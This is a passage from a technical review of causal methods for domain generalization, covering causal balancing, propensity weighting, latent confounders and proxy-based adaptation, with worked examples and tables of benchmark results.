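4. For each image drawn, choose a of the other labels at random. For each of those labels, add the image from the same domain with the closest score.
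5. Train any classifier on the resulting batch.

Once the score is known, Z gives no further information about the label, so matching on the score is enough. In the cow example, every photograph on grass has the score (0.9, 0.1), and each sampled cow on grass is matched with a camel on grass. If the method breaks ties at random, each camel on grass appears nine times as often as each cow on grass. The weights 5 and 0.56 have the same ratio, so the effective sample size falls in the same way.

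With perfect matches and a = m − 1, the label and Z are independent in the batch. If a is smaller, some correlation remains. For example, if one of ten labels has a 90% share at some value of Z, four matches reduce the share to 19% and nine reduce it to 10%. However, more matches mean more poor ones.

To identify Z, the first step needs more than nk label–domain pairs, where n is the number of coordinates and k is the number of parameters for each. Many classes can therefore make up for few domains. For normal coordinates whose means and variances vary (k = 2), two classes and two domains allow only one coordinate. VLCS, with five classes and three training domains, allows seven. Office-Home, with 65 classes and three training domains, allows 97.

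### Why a balanced classifier has the best worst case

Wang and colleagues prove that a classifier trained on balanced data is minimax optimal, meaning that it has the lowest worst-domain loss of any classifier that is optimal for some domain. Their proof relies on a comparison with uniform guessing and on two further conditions.

The first condition is that, in balanced data, errors in reading the label from the image are independent of errors in reading Z. This would fail if cows were harder to see on sand than on grass. When the condition holds, the balanced classifier is never worse than guessing on average, because it relies only on evidence about the label that works the same way in every domain. The second condition is that the best classifier for any unbalanced domain does worse than guessing in some other domain.

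With the blurred photographs, the best classifier for the training data has a cross-entropy loss of 0.28 in training and 1.70 when the link reverses. Guessing has a loss of 0.69, and the balanced classifier has a loss of 0.56 in both domains.

The second condition is more restrictive than it looks. If only 51% of the animals on grass were cows, and 51% of those on sand were camels, the best classifier would barely use the ground and would beat guessing in every domain. The conclusion still holds in this example because the balanced classifier's loss is 0.56 in every domain, and no classifier can achieve a lower loss in the balanced domain.

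### Results for causal balancing

Wang and colleagues tested balanced batches with four training methods on the original Colored MNIST, which has noisy labels, and on a version with ten classes and ten colours. A classifier that ignores colour can score at most 75% on both. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with settings chosen on the training domains.

| Training method | Ten classes, random batches | Ten classes, balanced | Two classes, random batches | Two classes, balanced |
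|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.3 | 69.8 | 10.0 | 37.6 |
| IRM | 13.1 | 63.8 | 10.2 | 31.1 |
| GroupDRO | 21.1 | 69.3 | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| CORAL | 13.1 | 70.1 | 9.9 | 57.2 |

GroupDRO minimises error on the worst-performing domain, and CORAL matches the distribution of features between domains. Balancing removed most of the harm with ten classes, but with two classes three of the four methods still scored below chance, which is consistent with the small number of label–domain pairs.

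The label noise also breaks the assumed graph. The image does not determine the noisy label, so a complete Z would have to include both the digit's shape and its colour. Balancing on that Z would make the whole image useless for predicting the label. The method works here only because the autoencoder captures colour and misses shape. Wang and colleagues similarly attribute the gain to how easily a small autoencoder learns colour.

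On the seven data sets of the DomainBed benchmark, balancing raised average accuracy from 66.6% to 68.2% for ERM and from 67.5% to 69.7% for CORAL, and the latter was the best result among more than 20 methods. Most of the improvement came from Colored MNIST. Over the other six data sets, the gains averaged 0.5 points for ERM and 0.1 for CORAL. Accuracy rose on DomainNet, which has 345 classes, but fell on VLCS by 1.4 points for ERM and 2.4 for CORAL.

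### Propensity weighting

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, weight the training loss instead of matching images. They adjust for the context factor with

P(y | do(s)) = Σ_z P(y, s, z) / P(s | z)

and so divide each image's loss by its propensity score P(s | z). A cow on grass gets a weight of 1/0.9 and a cow on sand 1/0.1, again a ratio of nine. Their error bound grows with the square root of the sum of 1/P(s | z)² over the images. In the example, the bound is as loose as it would be with 72 balanced photographs.

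To estimate the scores, the method splits each image into high frequencies, such as edges, and low frequencies, such as broad areas of colour. It treats the high frequencies as S and the low ones as Z, groups each into clusters and counts how often S and Z clusters occur together. It also creates extra training images by mixing in low frequencies from other images. The split may not match the causal factors, since a camel's sandy coat is also a broad area of colour.

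Qin and colleagues argue that a hidden common cause cannot explain spurious correlations. In their graph with a common cause of Z and Y, the effect of S on Y is unconfounded, yet ERM fails on biased Colored MNIST. They conclude that the correlation instead comes from conditioning on a common effect, the learned representation. This does not follow, because the common-cause graph also implies that ERM will fail. A common cause makes Z predictive of Y, and ERM uses whatever is predictive.

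They added the method to causal balancing and tested it on six DomainBed data sets. Average accuracy rose from 72.3% to 73.4% with ERM and from 74.0% to 74.8% with CORAL. Part of the ERM gain is doubtful, because they list 85.2% for balanced ERM on PACS, where Wang and colleagues reported 86.1%. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from fixed cameras, weighting without the mixed images reduced the accuracy of balanced ERM from 48.0% to 46.2%. They did not test weighting with ordinary ERM.

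### When the cause of the label shifts

Camels may be more common in a new region, which changes the distribution of S and the label frequencies. Many adaptation methods train a representation to have the same distribution in every domain. If cows make up 50% of the animals in training and 10% in the new domain, a classifier built on such a representation predicts "cow" equally often in both, so its error rates in the two domains must add up to at least 40%.

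In *Identifying Latent Causal Content for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call this case latent covariate shift, in which P(S) changes while P(Y | S) stays the same. They assume labelled data from several domains and unlabelled images from the new one. In their graph, S causes both Y and Z, and each factor has its own noise term, whose distribution depends on the domain.

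This graph has no hidden confounder within a domain. In any single domain, the arrow S → Z can produce the same dependence as a confounder U, but a shift in P(U) would change the equation for Z, which the model holds fixed. The arrow is not identifiable, because a model with Z = S + N and image f(S, Z) produces the same images as one with no arrow, where Z = N and the image is f(S, S + Z). The 2022 paper proves that S is still identifiable up to scaling if the domains vary enough to recover the noise terms, because only the noise behind S is related to the label. The final version, *Latent Covariate Shift* (2025), guarantees only that S is recovered as a block, so its coordinates may be mixed together.

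The method, iLCC-MSDA, trains a variational autoencoder to recover the noise terms and predicts the label from those behind S. An extra term rewards confident predictions in the new domain. The tests used PACS, resampled so that label frequencies differed between domains, and TerraIncognita. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the most uneven version of PACS and for TerraIncognita.

| Method | PACS, most uneven labels | TerraIncognita |
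|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7 | 58.9 |
| IRM | 80.3 | 58.7 |
| LaCIM | 71.9 | 58.8 |
| iLCC-MSDA | 86.0 | 63.2 |
| iLCC-MSDA without the confidence term | 75.7 | 58.4 |

Without the confidence term, the method was less accurate than ERM on both data sets. The identifiability result doesn't depend on that term, so the tests give little evidence that recovering S caused the improvement. LaCIM also scored far below ERM on PACS, which it did not do in its own paper.

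CSG and latent covariate shift treat the informative features as causes of the label, while causal balancing treats the image as an effect of the label. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Ng, Li and colleagues, 2025) allows for both by dividing the representation into the label's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects.

### Combinations that never occur in training

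Now suppose that all 100 cows stand on grass and all 100 camels on sand. The labels could refer to the animal or the ground, and no amount of similar data would show which. Every propensity score is 1, so weighting reduces to ERM. Causal balancing still finds a "closest" camel for each cow, but that camel stands on sand, so animal and ground remain correlated in the batch. A user would notice this only by checking the distances between the scores of matched examples.

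CSG-ind assigns some prior probability to cows on sand. Liu and colleagues count this wider coverage as an advantage of the independent prior, but the image generator has never been trained on that combination. A model with the roles of animal and ground swapped would also fit the data equally well. Unlabelled photographs of cows on sand would not resolve this ambiguity for CSG-DA, because both versions could explain them.

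The problem is milder if only cows on sand are missing from the training data. Camels on grass show that grass does not make an animal a cow. But every animal on sand is still a camel, so the label "cow" could mean "cow-shaped" or "cow-shaped and on grass". Ruling out the second meaning requires an assumption about how the factors combine. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies when a model can extrapolate in this way, given only a few examples from the new domain.

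Artificial images could also fill the empty group. Qin and colleagues' mixing step could combine a cow's edges with the colours of a photograph of a camel on sand, but the cow would then take on some of the camel's colour too.

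## Hidden confounders between latent variables in a known causal graph

In Suter and colleagues' image model, the factors share a hidden cause but do not cause one another. In medicine, one latent variable often affects the next while an unrecorded cause affects both. Li and colleagues study this harder case by dropping causal sufficiency among the latent variables and asking which ones a learner can still separate using data from several domains.

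In their example from epilepsy research, a patient's sleep (V₁) affects the drug treatment (V₂), which affects seizures (V₃). Socioeconomic factors, such as income, affect both sleep and treatment, so they are the hidden confounder U. The training data contain only electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity, from hospitals in countries where patients sleep different amounts.

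The clinicians in the example want to generate realistic EEGs that show the effect of a different drug. If the learned coordinate for the drug also encodes sleep, changing it will alter the EEG in ways unrelated to the drug. A predictor that relied on this coordinate could also fail in a hospital where the correlation between sleep and treatment is different.

### The graph, the hospitals and the interventions

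The causal graph is V₁ → V₂ → V₃ with an added bidirected edge, V₁ ↔ V₂, which shows that the hidden confounder U makes the noise terms of V₁ and V₂ dependent. Variables connected by a path of bidirected edges form a confounded component. Here sleep (V₁) and drug (V₂) form one component, and seizures (V₃) form another.

The EEG is X = f(V₁, V₂, V₃), where f is smooth, invertible and the same in every hospital. U affects the EEG only through these three variables, so a fourth coordinate could at most estimate U, as with LANCA's spare coordinates. The conditions on f are demanding because every EEG must determine the patient's exact sleep, treatment and seizure control, and hospitals with different recording equipment would not share the same f.

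A selection diagram is the causal graph with a selection node pointing to each variable whose equation or noise distribution differs between domains. If the hospitals differ only in how much patients sleep, a selection node points to V₁. If they differ in the distribution of income, which is a latent shift, selection nodes point to both V₁ and V₂.

Some of the data may also come from interventions. A soft intervention changes a variable's equation but keeps its direct causes, as when a hospital adopts new prescribing guidelines. A perfect intervention removes every arrow into the variable, including bidirected edges, as when a trial assigns drugs at random. The method requires knowing which variables each intervention targeted.

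Hospitals and interventions need separate labels. Suppose seizures respond differently to treatment in two hospitals, but one neurologist then treats patients in both and controls every step. The treatment mechanism is now the same in both hospitals, so that comparison no longer needs a selection node on seizures. Data from two interventions on sleep in different hospitals may also differ in seizures, and treating both as interventions in a single hospital would hide that difference.

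### Separating only what matters

Most earlier work tries to separate every latent variable from all the others. Li and colleagues let the user choose a target variable and the variables to separate from it. A learned coordinate V̂ᵢ is free of Vⱼ if, in every model that fits both the selection diagram and the EEG distributions, it is a function only of latent variables other than Vⱼ.

For example, a company that generates pictures of faces may want to change a person's age without changing their gender. If its photographs contain many old men and young women, age and gender are correlated. The model doesn't need to separate hair colour from age, because making a face older should also turn the hair grey.

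Disentanglement can hold in one direction but not the other. For example, the learned seizure coordinate may not depend on sleep even though the learned sleep coordinate still depends on seizures. A disentanglement map records both directions, with an arrow from each true variable to every learned coordinate that may depend on it. With three variables, the map starts with nine arrows, and each proof of disentanglement removes some of them.

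### Comparing distributions

The joint density of the three variables in the epilepsy example is

p(v₁, v₂, v₃) = p(v₁) p(v₂ | v₁) p(v₃ | v₂)

Suppose that two sets of EEGs differ only in how seizures respond to the drug. If we subtract the log densities, the factors for sleep and drug cancel, as does the distortion caused by f. The learned variables must give the same difference:

log p²(v₃ | v₂) − log p¹(v₃ | v₂) = log p²(v̂₃ | v̂₂) − log p¹(v̂₃ | v̂₂)

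Sleep does not appear on the left, so the derivative of the right-hand side with respect to v₁ must be zero:

0 = a · ∂v̂₂/∂v₁ + b · ∂v̂₃/∂v₁

where a and b are the derivatives of the right-hand side with respect to v̂₂ and v̂₃. This is one equation with two unknowns. Another set of EEGs, in which the response to the drug changes in a different way, gives a second equation. Unless the two equations are proportional, both unknowns are zero, so the learned drug and seizure coordinates contain no sleep.

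LaCIM's proof also subtracts log densities, but it assumes exponential-family distributions to get linear equations. Li and colleagues avoid the exponential-family assumption by working with derivatives, though they do assume that the distributions change in sufficiently different ways, which rules out proportional equations.

A bidirected edge makes fewer factors cancel. Without U, a change in the sleep equation would alter only p(v₁), and one comparison would isolate sleep. With U, the change also alters p(v₂ | v₁), even though the drug equation stays the same, because the same amount of sleep now gives different evidence about income. The least-squares slope in the blood-pressure model changed with Var(E) for the same reason, although the equation for Y stayed the same.

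In general, three kinds of variable remain after a comparison: those whose mechanisms changed, the other members of their confounded components, and the direct causes of all of these. If only the mechanism for sleep changes, sleep and drug therefore remain. If the distribution of income shifts instead, the same two variables remain, so this case is no harder to handle.

The set can grow further in a larger graph. In V₁ → V₂ ↔ V₃ → V₄, a soft intervention on V₂ leaves V₁, V₂ and V₃ in the set. If the bidirected edge were an ordinary arrow from V₂ to V₃, only V₁ and V₂ would remain.

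### Three graphical criteria

Li and colleagues turn these comparisons into three rules, all of which use only the graph and the list of interventions:

- **Removing cancelled variables.** Suppose k variables remain across a group of comparisons with the same baseline. If there are at least k comparisons, and each variable can be matched to a different comparison in which it remains, then the k learned coordinates are free of every variable that cancelled.
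- **Separating variables that remain.** Two remaining variables that are independent given the others can be separated using second derivatives. If all k variables remain in every comparison, this takes 2k comparisons, plus one for each pair that is still dependent given the rest.
- **Reversing a separation.** Suppose all the other learned coordinates are free of Vᵢ, and a perfect intervention makes Vᵢ independent of the other variables. Then V̂ᵢ is free of them too.

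Separating the remaining variables can require many distributions. Separating sleep from seizures in this way requires eight comparisons under the rule, and therefore nine distributions, because k is 3 and two pairs are still dependent. In their technical report, Li and colleagues show that the choice of interventions also matters. Ordinary data with four interventions on sleep and four on drug and seizures together are enough, but ordinary data with seven on sleep and two on drug and seizures together are not, because seizures then remain in too few comparisons.

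### Running CRID by hand

The algorithm, called CRID, applies the three rules repeatedly until no more arrows disappear from the map. It tries every distribution as the baseline.

Li and colleagues introduce the epilepsy example with hospitals that differ in sleep, but their worked calculation puts the difference in seizures. The calculation uses four distributions: ordinary data from hospital 1, ordinary data from hospital 2, data from hospital 2 after a soft intervention on seizures, and data from hospital 1 after random assignment of the drug. With the ordinary data from hospital 1 as the baseline, the comparisons are:

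| Compared with hospital 1 | Mechanism that changes | Variables that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 | Seizures | Drug, seizures |
| Hospital 2, intervention on seizures | Seizures | Drug, seizures |
| Hospital 1, random drug | Drug | Sleep, drug |

CRID then removes arrows as follows:

1. Drug and seizures remain in two comparisons, and sleep cancels in both. The learned drug and seizure coordinates are therefore free of sleep, which removes two arrows.
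2. Random assignment makes sleep independent of drug and seizures. The other two coordinates are already free of sleep, so the reversal rule applies. The learned sleep coordinate is free of drug and seizures, which removes two more arrows.
3. On the second pass, CRID returns to the comparison with the random drug, in which seizures cancel. One comparison would normally be too few for two variables, but the learned sleep coordinate is already free of seizures. Only one unknown is left, and it must be zero. The learned drug coordinate is therefore free of seizures.

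A further pass removes nothing, so the final map is:

| Learned coordinate | May depend on |
|---|---|
| Sleep | Sleep |
| Drug | Drug |
| Seizures | Drug, seizures |

This separates the drug from sleep despite their hidden common cause. It also recovers sleep without any intervention on sleep.

The result is weaker if the hospitals differ in sleep, as in the original story. Comparing the ordinary data from the two hospitals then leaves only terms in sleep and drug, as does comparing ordinary and random treatment in hospital 1. Together, these comparisons show that the learned sleep and drug coordinates do not depend on seizures. But only one comparison, between the two distributions from hospital 2, leaves terms in drug and seizures without sleep. CRID therefore cannot achieve the clinicians' aim of separating the drug from sleep. A second, different soft intervention on seizures in hospital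 2 would supply the missing equation and give the same map as before.

If the drug is the only variable of interest, two randomised trials in one hospital are enough, provided they use different dose distributions. Randomisation breaks the links from sleep and income to the drug in both trials, so only p(v₂) differs between them. Comparing the two trials then makes the learned drug coordinate a function of the drug alone.

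One perfect intervention on each latent variable may not be enough to identify the variables. Li and colleagues give a counterexample for a pair V₁ ↔ V₂, but the printed numbers do not produce matching data. In a corrected version, V₁ and V₂ are normal with mean 0, variances 1 and 4, and covariance 1, and each intervention sets its target's variance to 2. The mixtures V₁ − V₂ and V₁ + V₂/2 then fit the same graph and data as V₁ and V₂. The mixtures are correlated in the observational data and independent after either intervention, and each keeps its variance when the other is the target.

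For linear mixtures of normal variables, this corrected counterexample works only if the two variances after intervention happen to have the same product as the original ones (here 2 × 2 = 1 × 4). CRID leaves the pair mixed whether or not this holds. Li and colleagues prove that the separations CRID finds are correct, but not that it finds all of them.

### What the experiments test

Li and colleagues simulated graphs with three or four latent variables, using 200,000 samples per distribution and ten training runs per graph. They gave a neural network the correct graph and measured the correlation between each learned coordinate and each true variable. Correlation is a loose test of whether the model has separated the variables, because a cause and its effect are correlated even when the separation is perfect.

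The results mostly agreed with CRID. In a chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃ with two soft interventions on V₃, the learned V₃ correlated much less with V₁ than with the true V₃. CRID also predicted that the learned V₂ would be free of V₁, but those correlations varied widely between runs. In a graph V₁ → V₂ ← V₃, interventions on V₁ and V₃ separated the two.

Only one of these simulations had a bidirected edge, V₂ ↔ V₃. The learned V₃ was separate from the other variables, as predicted. However, both training distributions came from perfect interventions on V₃, which remove that edge, so the hidden confounder produced no correlation in the data. The test therefore does not show how well the network performs when a hidden confounder does.

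Li and colleagues also edited images that each contained a coloured digit and a coloured bar. Changing the learned coordinate for either colour did not affect the digit or the writing style. Changing the digit's coordinate often altered the style, and sometimes the colours, even when the digit stayed the same. This agreed with the map, which did not guarantee a separate coordinate for the digit.

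None of these experiments trains a predictor in one domain and tests it in another, and the theory does not guarantee that prediction in a new domain would improve. If a label depends only on the three latent variables, through a fixed mechanism with independent noise, then P(Y | X) is the same in every hospital, as with sharp photographs in LaCIM. This holds even if the learned coordinates are mixed. Separate coordinates might still help when training data are scarce, because a predictor could ignore the irrelevant ones. But if income affects the label directly, P(Y | X) can change with the distribution of income even when the coordinates are perfectly separate.

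### The cost of supplying the graph

The main drawback of CRID is that someone has to specify the latent graph, including its bidirected edges, before training. Li and colleagues expect the graph to come from experts or from modelling assumptions. They point out that data usually narrow the graph down only to a group of equivalent graphs, even when all the variables of interest are observed.

A missing bidirected edge can make CRID's map wrong. If an analyst overlooks income and omits V₁ ↔ V₂, and the hospitals differ in sleep, CRID would use a single comparison to mark the learned sleep coordinate as containing only sleep, but the true graph does not support this. CRID cannot detect the mistake because it does not use the EEGs.

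Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, recover an unknown latent graph, but they assume that no hidden confounder affects the latent variables. Their main result, in a version revised in 2026, covers equations of the form

Zᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of Zᵢ) + Gaussian noise

The functions and the noise can change between domains, and nobody needs to know which ones changed. The method first finds a variable that has no effects on the others. Such a variable appears in the log density only through the term

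−(zᵢ − fᵢ(direct causes))² / (2σᵢ²)

whose second derivative with respect to zᵢ is constant. For a variable with effects, this derivative generally varies if the equations are nonlinear. The method finds the direct causes of the chosen variable, sets it aside and repeats the process with the rest.

For the chain sleep → drug → seizures without U, the guarantee is the same as for CRID's final map. Sleep and drug separate, but seizures may stay mixed with the drug. Ng and colleagues' formula requires at least 14 domains for this chain, while CRID requires four distributions. The method also relies on there being no confounders, because it treats every variable that still depends on the chosen one, given the rest, as a direct cause. A variable that only shared a hidden cause with the chosen one would show the same dependence. The main tests are simulations with three latent variables and do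 not measure prediction in new domains.

Xu, Hyvärinen and Magliacane (2026), in *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding*, do allow hidden confounders, but between observed variables. Their method, LinADMG, would suit a table that recorded sleep, drug dose and seizures, not a set of EEGs. It assumes

X = BX + Z

where X now stands for all the observed variables, B contains their direct effects on each other and Z contains the noise terms. In the blood-pressure model, for instance, the noise terms are U + E and U + N, which share U. B must be the same in every domain, while the noise distribution varies.

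LinADMG uses this variation to recover the noise terms up to their order and scale. It then uses the absence of causal cycles to work out B, and draws a bidirected edge between any two variables whose noise terms are dependent. Xu and colleagues prove that this recovers every direct effect if the noise terms are identifiable. Recovering the bidirected edges also requires that confounders do not cancel out. For example, if U₁ and U₂ are independent normal variables with equal variance, noise terms of U₁ + U₂ and U₁ − U₂ are independent, so the method would miss the confounding.

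The three approaches make different assumptions:

| | Li and colleagues | Ng and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables in the graph | Latent | Latent | Observed |
| Hidden confounders | Allowed between latent variables | Not allowed | Allowed between observed variables |
| Causal graph | Supplied | Recovered | Recovered |
| Equations | No fixed form | Nonlinear, Gaussian noise | Linear |

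None of them recovers an unknown graph whose latent variables share hidden confounders.

Xu and colleagues tested LinADMG using data modelled on a factory assembly line, with some variables hidden. They scored the recovered edges with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect graph. With the original nonlinear equations, neither of the two versions they tested scored above 0.09 for direct effects. With linear equations on the same graph, the better version scored 0.51 for direct effects and 0.80 for bidirected edges. These scores don't measure how well the method predicts in a new domain. Even a perfect estimate of B would give only the causal slope, which can predict poorly when U shifts.

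## Recovering a shifted confounder from proxy variables

The causal slope predicts poorly after a shift in U because it doesn't account for how common each value of U has become. A proxy W, which is a noisy measurement of U, can supply that information. In medicine, the region where a patient lives could be a proxy for their income.

Proxy methods assume a latent shift, in which the distribution P(U) of the confounder changes between domains but the distribution of the proxies W, inputs X and labels Y given U does not. U is unobserved in both domains. The training data contain X, W and Y, while data from the new domain contain X, W or both, but usually not Y.

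In the binary stork example, let W = 1 mean that a census classes the region as rural, with P(W = 1 | U = 1) = 0.9 and P(W = 1 | U = 0) = 0.2. Then

P(W = 1) = 0.2 + 0.7 · P(U = 1)

If 27% of the regions in the new domain are rural, P(U = 1) must be 0.07/0.7 = 0.1. Reweighting the training probabilities with this value changes the prediction for X = 1 from 0.68 to the correct 0.385.

If both proxy probabilities were 0.5, half the regions would be rural whatever the value of P(U = 1), so W would be useless for estimating it. W is almost as useless when the probabilities are nearly equal. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, an error of one percentage point in P(W = 1) becomes an error of 1.4 points in P(U = 1), compared with 20 points when the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.50.

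With more values, the equation becomes P(W) = P(W | U) P(U), where P(W | U) is a matrix with one column for each value of U. The equation has a unique solution for P(U) if the columns are linearly independent, which means the rank of the matrix equals the number of values of U. W therefore needs at least as many values as U.

It is not enough for the columns to differ. Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies*, give a counterexample with these proxy distributions:

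| | U = 1 | U = 2 | U = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| W = 2 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| W = 3 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The column for U = 1 is 30% of the column for U = 2 plus 70% of the column for U = 3. A domain where U is always 1 therefore produces the same proxy data as a domain where U is 2 with probability 0.3 and 3 with probability 0.7. In the counterexample, the outcome probabilities for U = 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so the outcome has probability 0.5 in the first domain and 0.27 in the second.

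The stork calculation used a known P(W | U). In practice it is usually unknown, because estimating it directly would require records of U. Some methods recover P(W | U) from the training data, and others do not need it.

### Recovering the proxy's accuracy

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recover P(W | U) by comparing two matrices of observed probabilities. Their method is easiest to follow in the stork example, where X has no effect on Y and the three variables W, X and Y are independent given U. The first matrix is

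A = [ 1, P(W=1) ; P(X=1), P(X=1, W=1) ] = [ 1, 0.55 ; 0.50, 0.38 ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The second matrix, B, adds the event Y = 1 to every entry:

B = [ 0.50, 0.38 ; 0.34, 0.292 ]

Each matrix is a sum of one term per value of U, and each term in B is the corresponding term in A multiplied by P(Y = 1 | u). The eigenvalues of A⁻¹B are therefore P(Y = 1 | U = 1) = 0.8 and P(Y = 1 | U = 0) = 0.2. Its left eigenvectors, scaled to begin with 1, are (1, 0.9) and (1, 0.2), and their second entries are the two unknown proxy probabilities. The calculation cannot determine which value of U is labelled 0 and which is labelled 1, but the labels do not affect predictions.

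If X affects Y directly, the three variables are no longer independent given U. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues then require a concept variable C that carries the whole effect of X on Y. For example, X could be a patient's raw health record, Y a diagnosis and C a doctor's summary of where an infection has spread. U may affect all four variables, but the only path from X to Y that avoids U is X → C → Y. For each fixed value of C, the matrix calculation works as before.

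The full method for discrete data is:

1. Choose a value of C and a value of Y, form A and B, and obtain P(W | U) from the eigenvectors.
2. Use P(W | U) to convert P(W | x) into P(u | x). In the stork example, P(W = 1 | X = 1) = 0.76 gives P(U = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8.
3. Find the ratio of new to old frequency for each value of U from the change in P(X). X = 1 is 0.52 times as common in the new domain and X = 0 is 1.48 times as common, which gives ratios of 0.2 for U = 1 and 1.8 for U = 0.
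4. Solve another linear system to obtain P(Y | x, u) from P(Y | x, W).
5. Reweight P(u | x) by these ratios, as if U had been recorded, and average P(Y | x, u) with the new weights.

Once a model has learned from the training data how X relates to U, it needs only X from the new domain to estimate the shift. *When Shift Happens* (2025) uses X in a similar way in a regression where the mean of U varies between domains. Pooled regression, IRM and V-REx all give the wrong sign for the relationship between X and Y. Adding summaries of each domain's X values, such as the mean and quantiles, helps to recover the right relationship, and proxies for U can improve the predictions further.

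The method relies on strong assumptions about C and W. If the doctor's summary leaves out a symptom that matters for the diagnosis, X affects Y other than through C and the eigenvectors are wrong. W must also be independent of X, C and Y given U. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are generally untestable because U is unobserved. U must also affect Y when C is held fixed, because otherwise the eigenvalues would be equal and would not determine the eigenvectors. Finally, every value of U in the new domain must occur in training.

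More proxies can replace the concept variable. Saha, Bates and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning*, use three proxies that are independent given U, such as a patient's scans, vital signs and clinical notes. If each proxy's distributions at the different values of U are linearly independent, the proxies' joint distribution determines P(U) and every P(W | U), up to relabelling. They use this to estimate causal effects within one population, but the recovered P(W | U) could also be used to measure a shift in P(U) in another population.

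### A simulated test of the concept method

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested their approach on simulated data in which P(U = 1) rose from 0.1 in training to 0.9 in the new domain. With discrete data, using the training P(Y | X) unchanged gave a root-mean-square error of 0.194. The eigenvector method reduced this to 0.056.

The matrix method becomes impractical with many variables, so they also trained an autoencoder to infer U. Its decoder follows the causal graph, predicting Y from C and U but not directly from X. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

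| Method | Training domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.956 | 0.686 |
| Covariate-shift weighting | 0.911 | 0.327 |
| Label-shift weighting | 0.956 | 0.685 |
| Autoencoder without the causal graph | 0.955 | 0.673 |
| Autoencoder with the causal graph | 0.943 | 0.813 |
| Correction with U observed in training | 0.784 | 0.917 |
| ERM trained on the new domain | 0.761 | 0.919 |

The autoencoder closed a little over half the gap between ordinary ERM and a model trained on labels from the new domain when it used the causal graph, and none of it without the graph. Observing U in training closed almost the whole gap, so most of the remaining error came from inferring U. A version of the eigenvector method for continuous data did worse than ERM when W was noisiest.

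### Bridge functions

Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid estimating U or P(W | U). They look for a bridge function h(x, w) that satisfies

E[Y | x, domain r] = Σ_w h(x, w) P(w | x, domain r)

in every domain r. For continuous proxies, an integral replaces the sum.

Such a function exists if h can be chosen so that its average over W equals E[Y | x, u] at every value of U:

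Σ_w h(x, w) P(w | u) = E[Y | x, u]

Domains differ only in the distribution of U, so averaging both sides over U gives the first equation in any domain, including the new one.

In the stork example, the solution is h = 0.886 for W = 1 and h = 0.029 for W = 0. Among regions with many storks in the new domain, 41.5% are rural. The prediction is therefore 0.886 × 0.415 + 0.029 × 0.585 = 0.385, which is correct.

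A learner can find these two numbers without knowing P(W | U) if it has labelled data from a second training domain. Suppose P(U = 1) is 0.2 there. At X = 1, the two domains give

0.76 · h(1) + 0.24 · h(0) = 0.68

0.55 · h(1) + 0.45 · h(0) = 0.50

and the only solution is again 0.886 and 0.029.

A single domain gives one equation with two unknowns. One of its many solutions is P(Y = 1 | X = 1, W), which is 0.768 for W = 1 and 0.4 for W = 0. Adding W to the model as another feature gives this solution. It fits the original training domain perfectly but wrongly predicts 0.553 in the new domain, because W, like X, is weaker evidence of U = 1 where U = 1 is rare.

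Tsai and colleagues also give a version with a concept variable C, where the bridge h(w, c) does not depend on x. Different values of X at the same value of C supply the extra equations, so one training domain can be enough. The stork example works this way even without a concept variable, because X has no effect on Y. The regions with few storks give 0.34 · h(1) + 0.66 · h(0) = 0.32, which has the same solution. If X affects Y and there is no concept variable, the bridge can change with x, and the extra equations must come from other labelled domains.

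Both versions need more from the new domain than the eigenvector method does. The multi-domain version needs unlabelled pairs of X and W, and the concept version also needs C. Once the model is ready, predicting for a new case requires only its X.

### Completeness and the number of domains

The equations determine the right predictor only if the training domains vary enough. Tsai and colleagues' completeness condition requires that, at each x, only the zero function of U has mean zero in every training domain. If U takes k values, the matrix of P(u | x, domain r) must have rank k, so a confounder with five values needs at least five domains. Two domains with the same P(U) count as one. The proxy must also satisfy the earlier rank condition on P(W | U), so that a bridge exists for any outcome.

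No finite number of domains is enough for an unrestricted continuous confounder. In a counterexample, U lies between −π and π, and its density given x in domain r is (1 + cos(ru)) / 2π. Suppose a candidate bridge has an error of cos((k + 1)u) at each value u of U. The error averages to zero in each of the first k domains, so the bridge fits them all perfectly, but the average error is 0.5 in domain k + 1.

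Tsai and colleagues expect the error to shrink as domains are added if the functions are smooth, and they report successful adaptation in a simulation with a continuous U and only two training domains. But the bridge function in that simulation was unusually simple. The outcome was Y = (2U − 1)X and the proxy had mean 2U − 1, so h(x, w) = xw was an exact solution.

### Estimating the bridge

For continuous data, Tsai and colleagues estimate the bridge with kernels. A kernel measures the similarity of two values and implicitly represents each value by a long list of features. The procedure has two regressions, both with a penalty on large coefficients:

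1. In each training domain, predict the average features of W from X.
2. On separate samples, predict Y from the features of X combined with the predicted features of W. The coefficients define h.

For the new domain, the method repeats the first regression on unlabelled pairs of X and W and keeps h unchanged. The second regression must use the predicted features of W, because with the actual values of W it would estimate E[Y | X, W], which changes with P(U).

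The method with several domains was tested on simulated data with a binary U and three training domains. The table gives AUROC.

| P(U=0), training domains | P(U=0), new domain | Pooled ERM | IRM | Bridge | Trained on new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.803 | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.943 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.932 | 0.943 |
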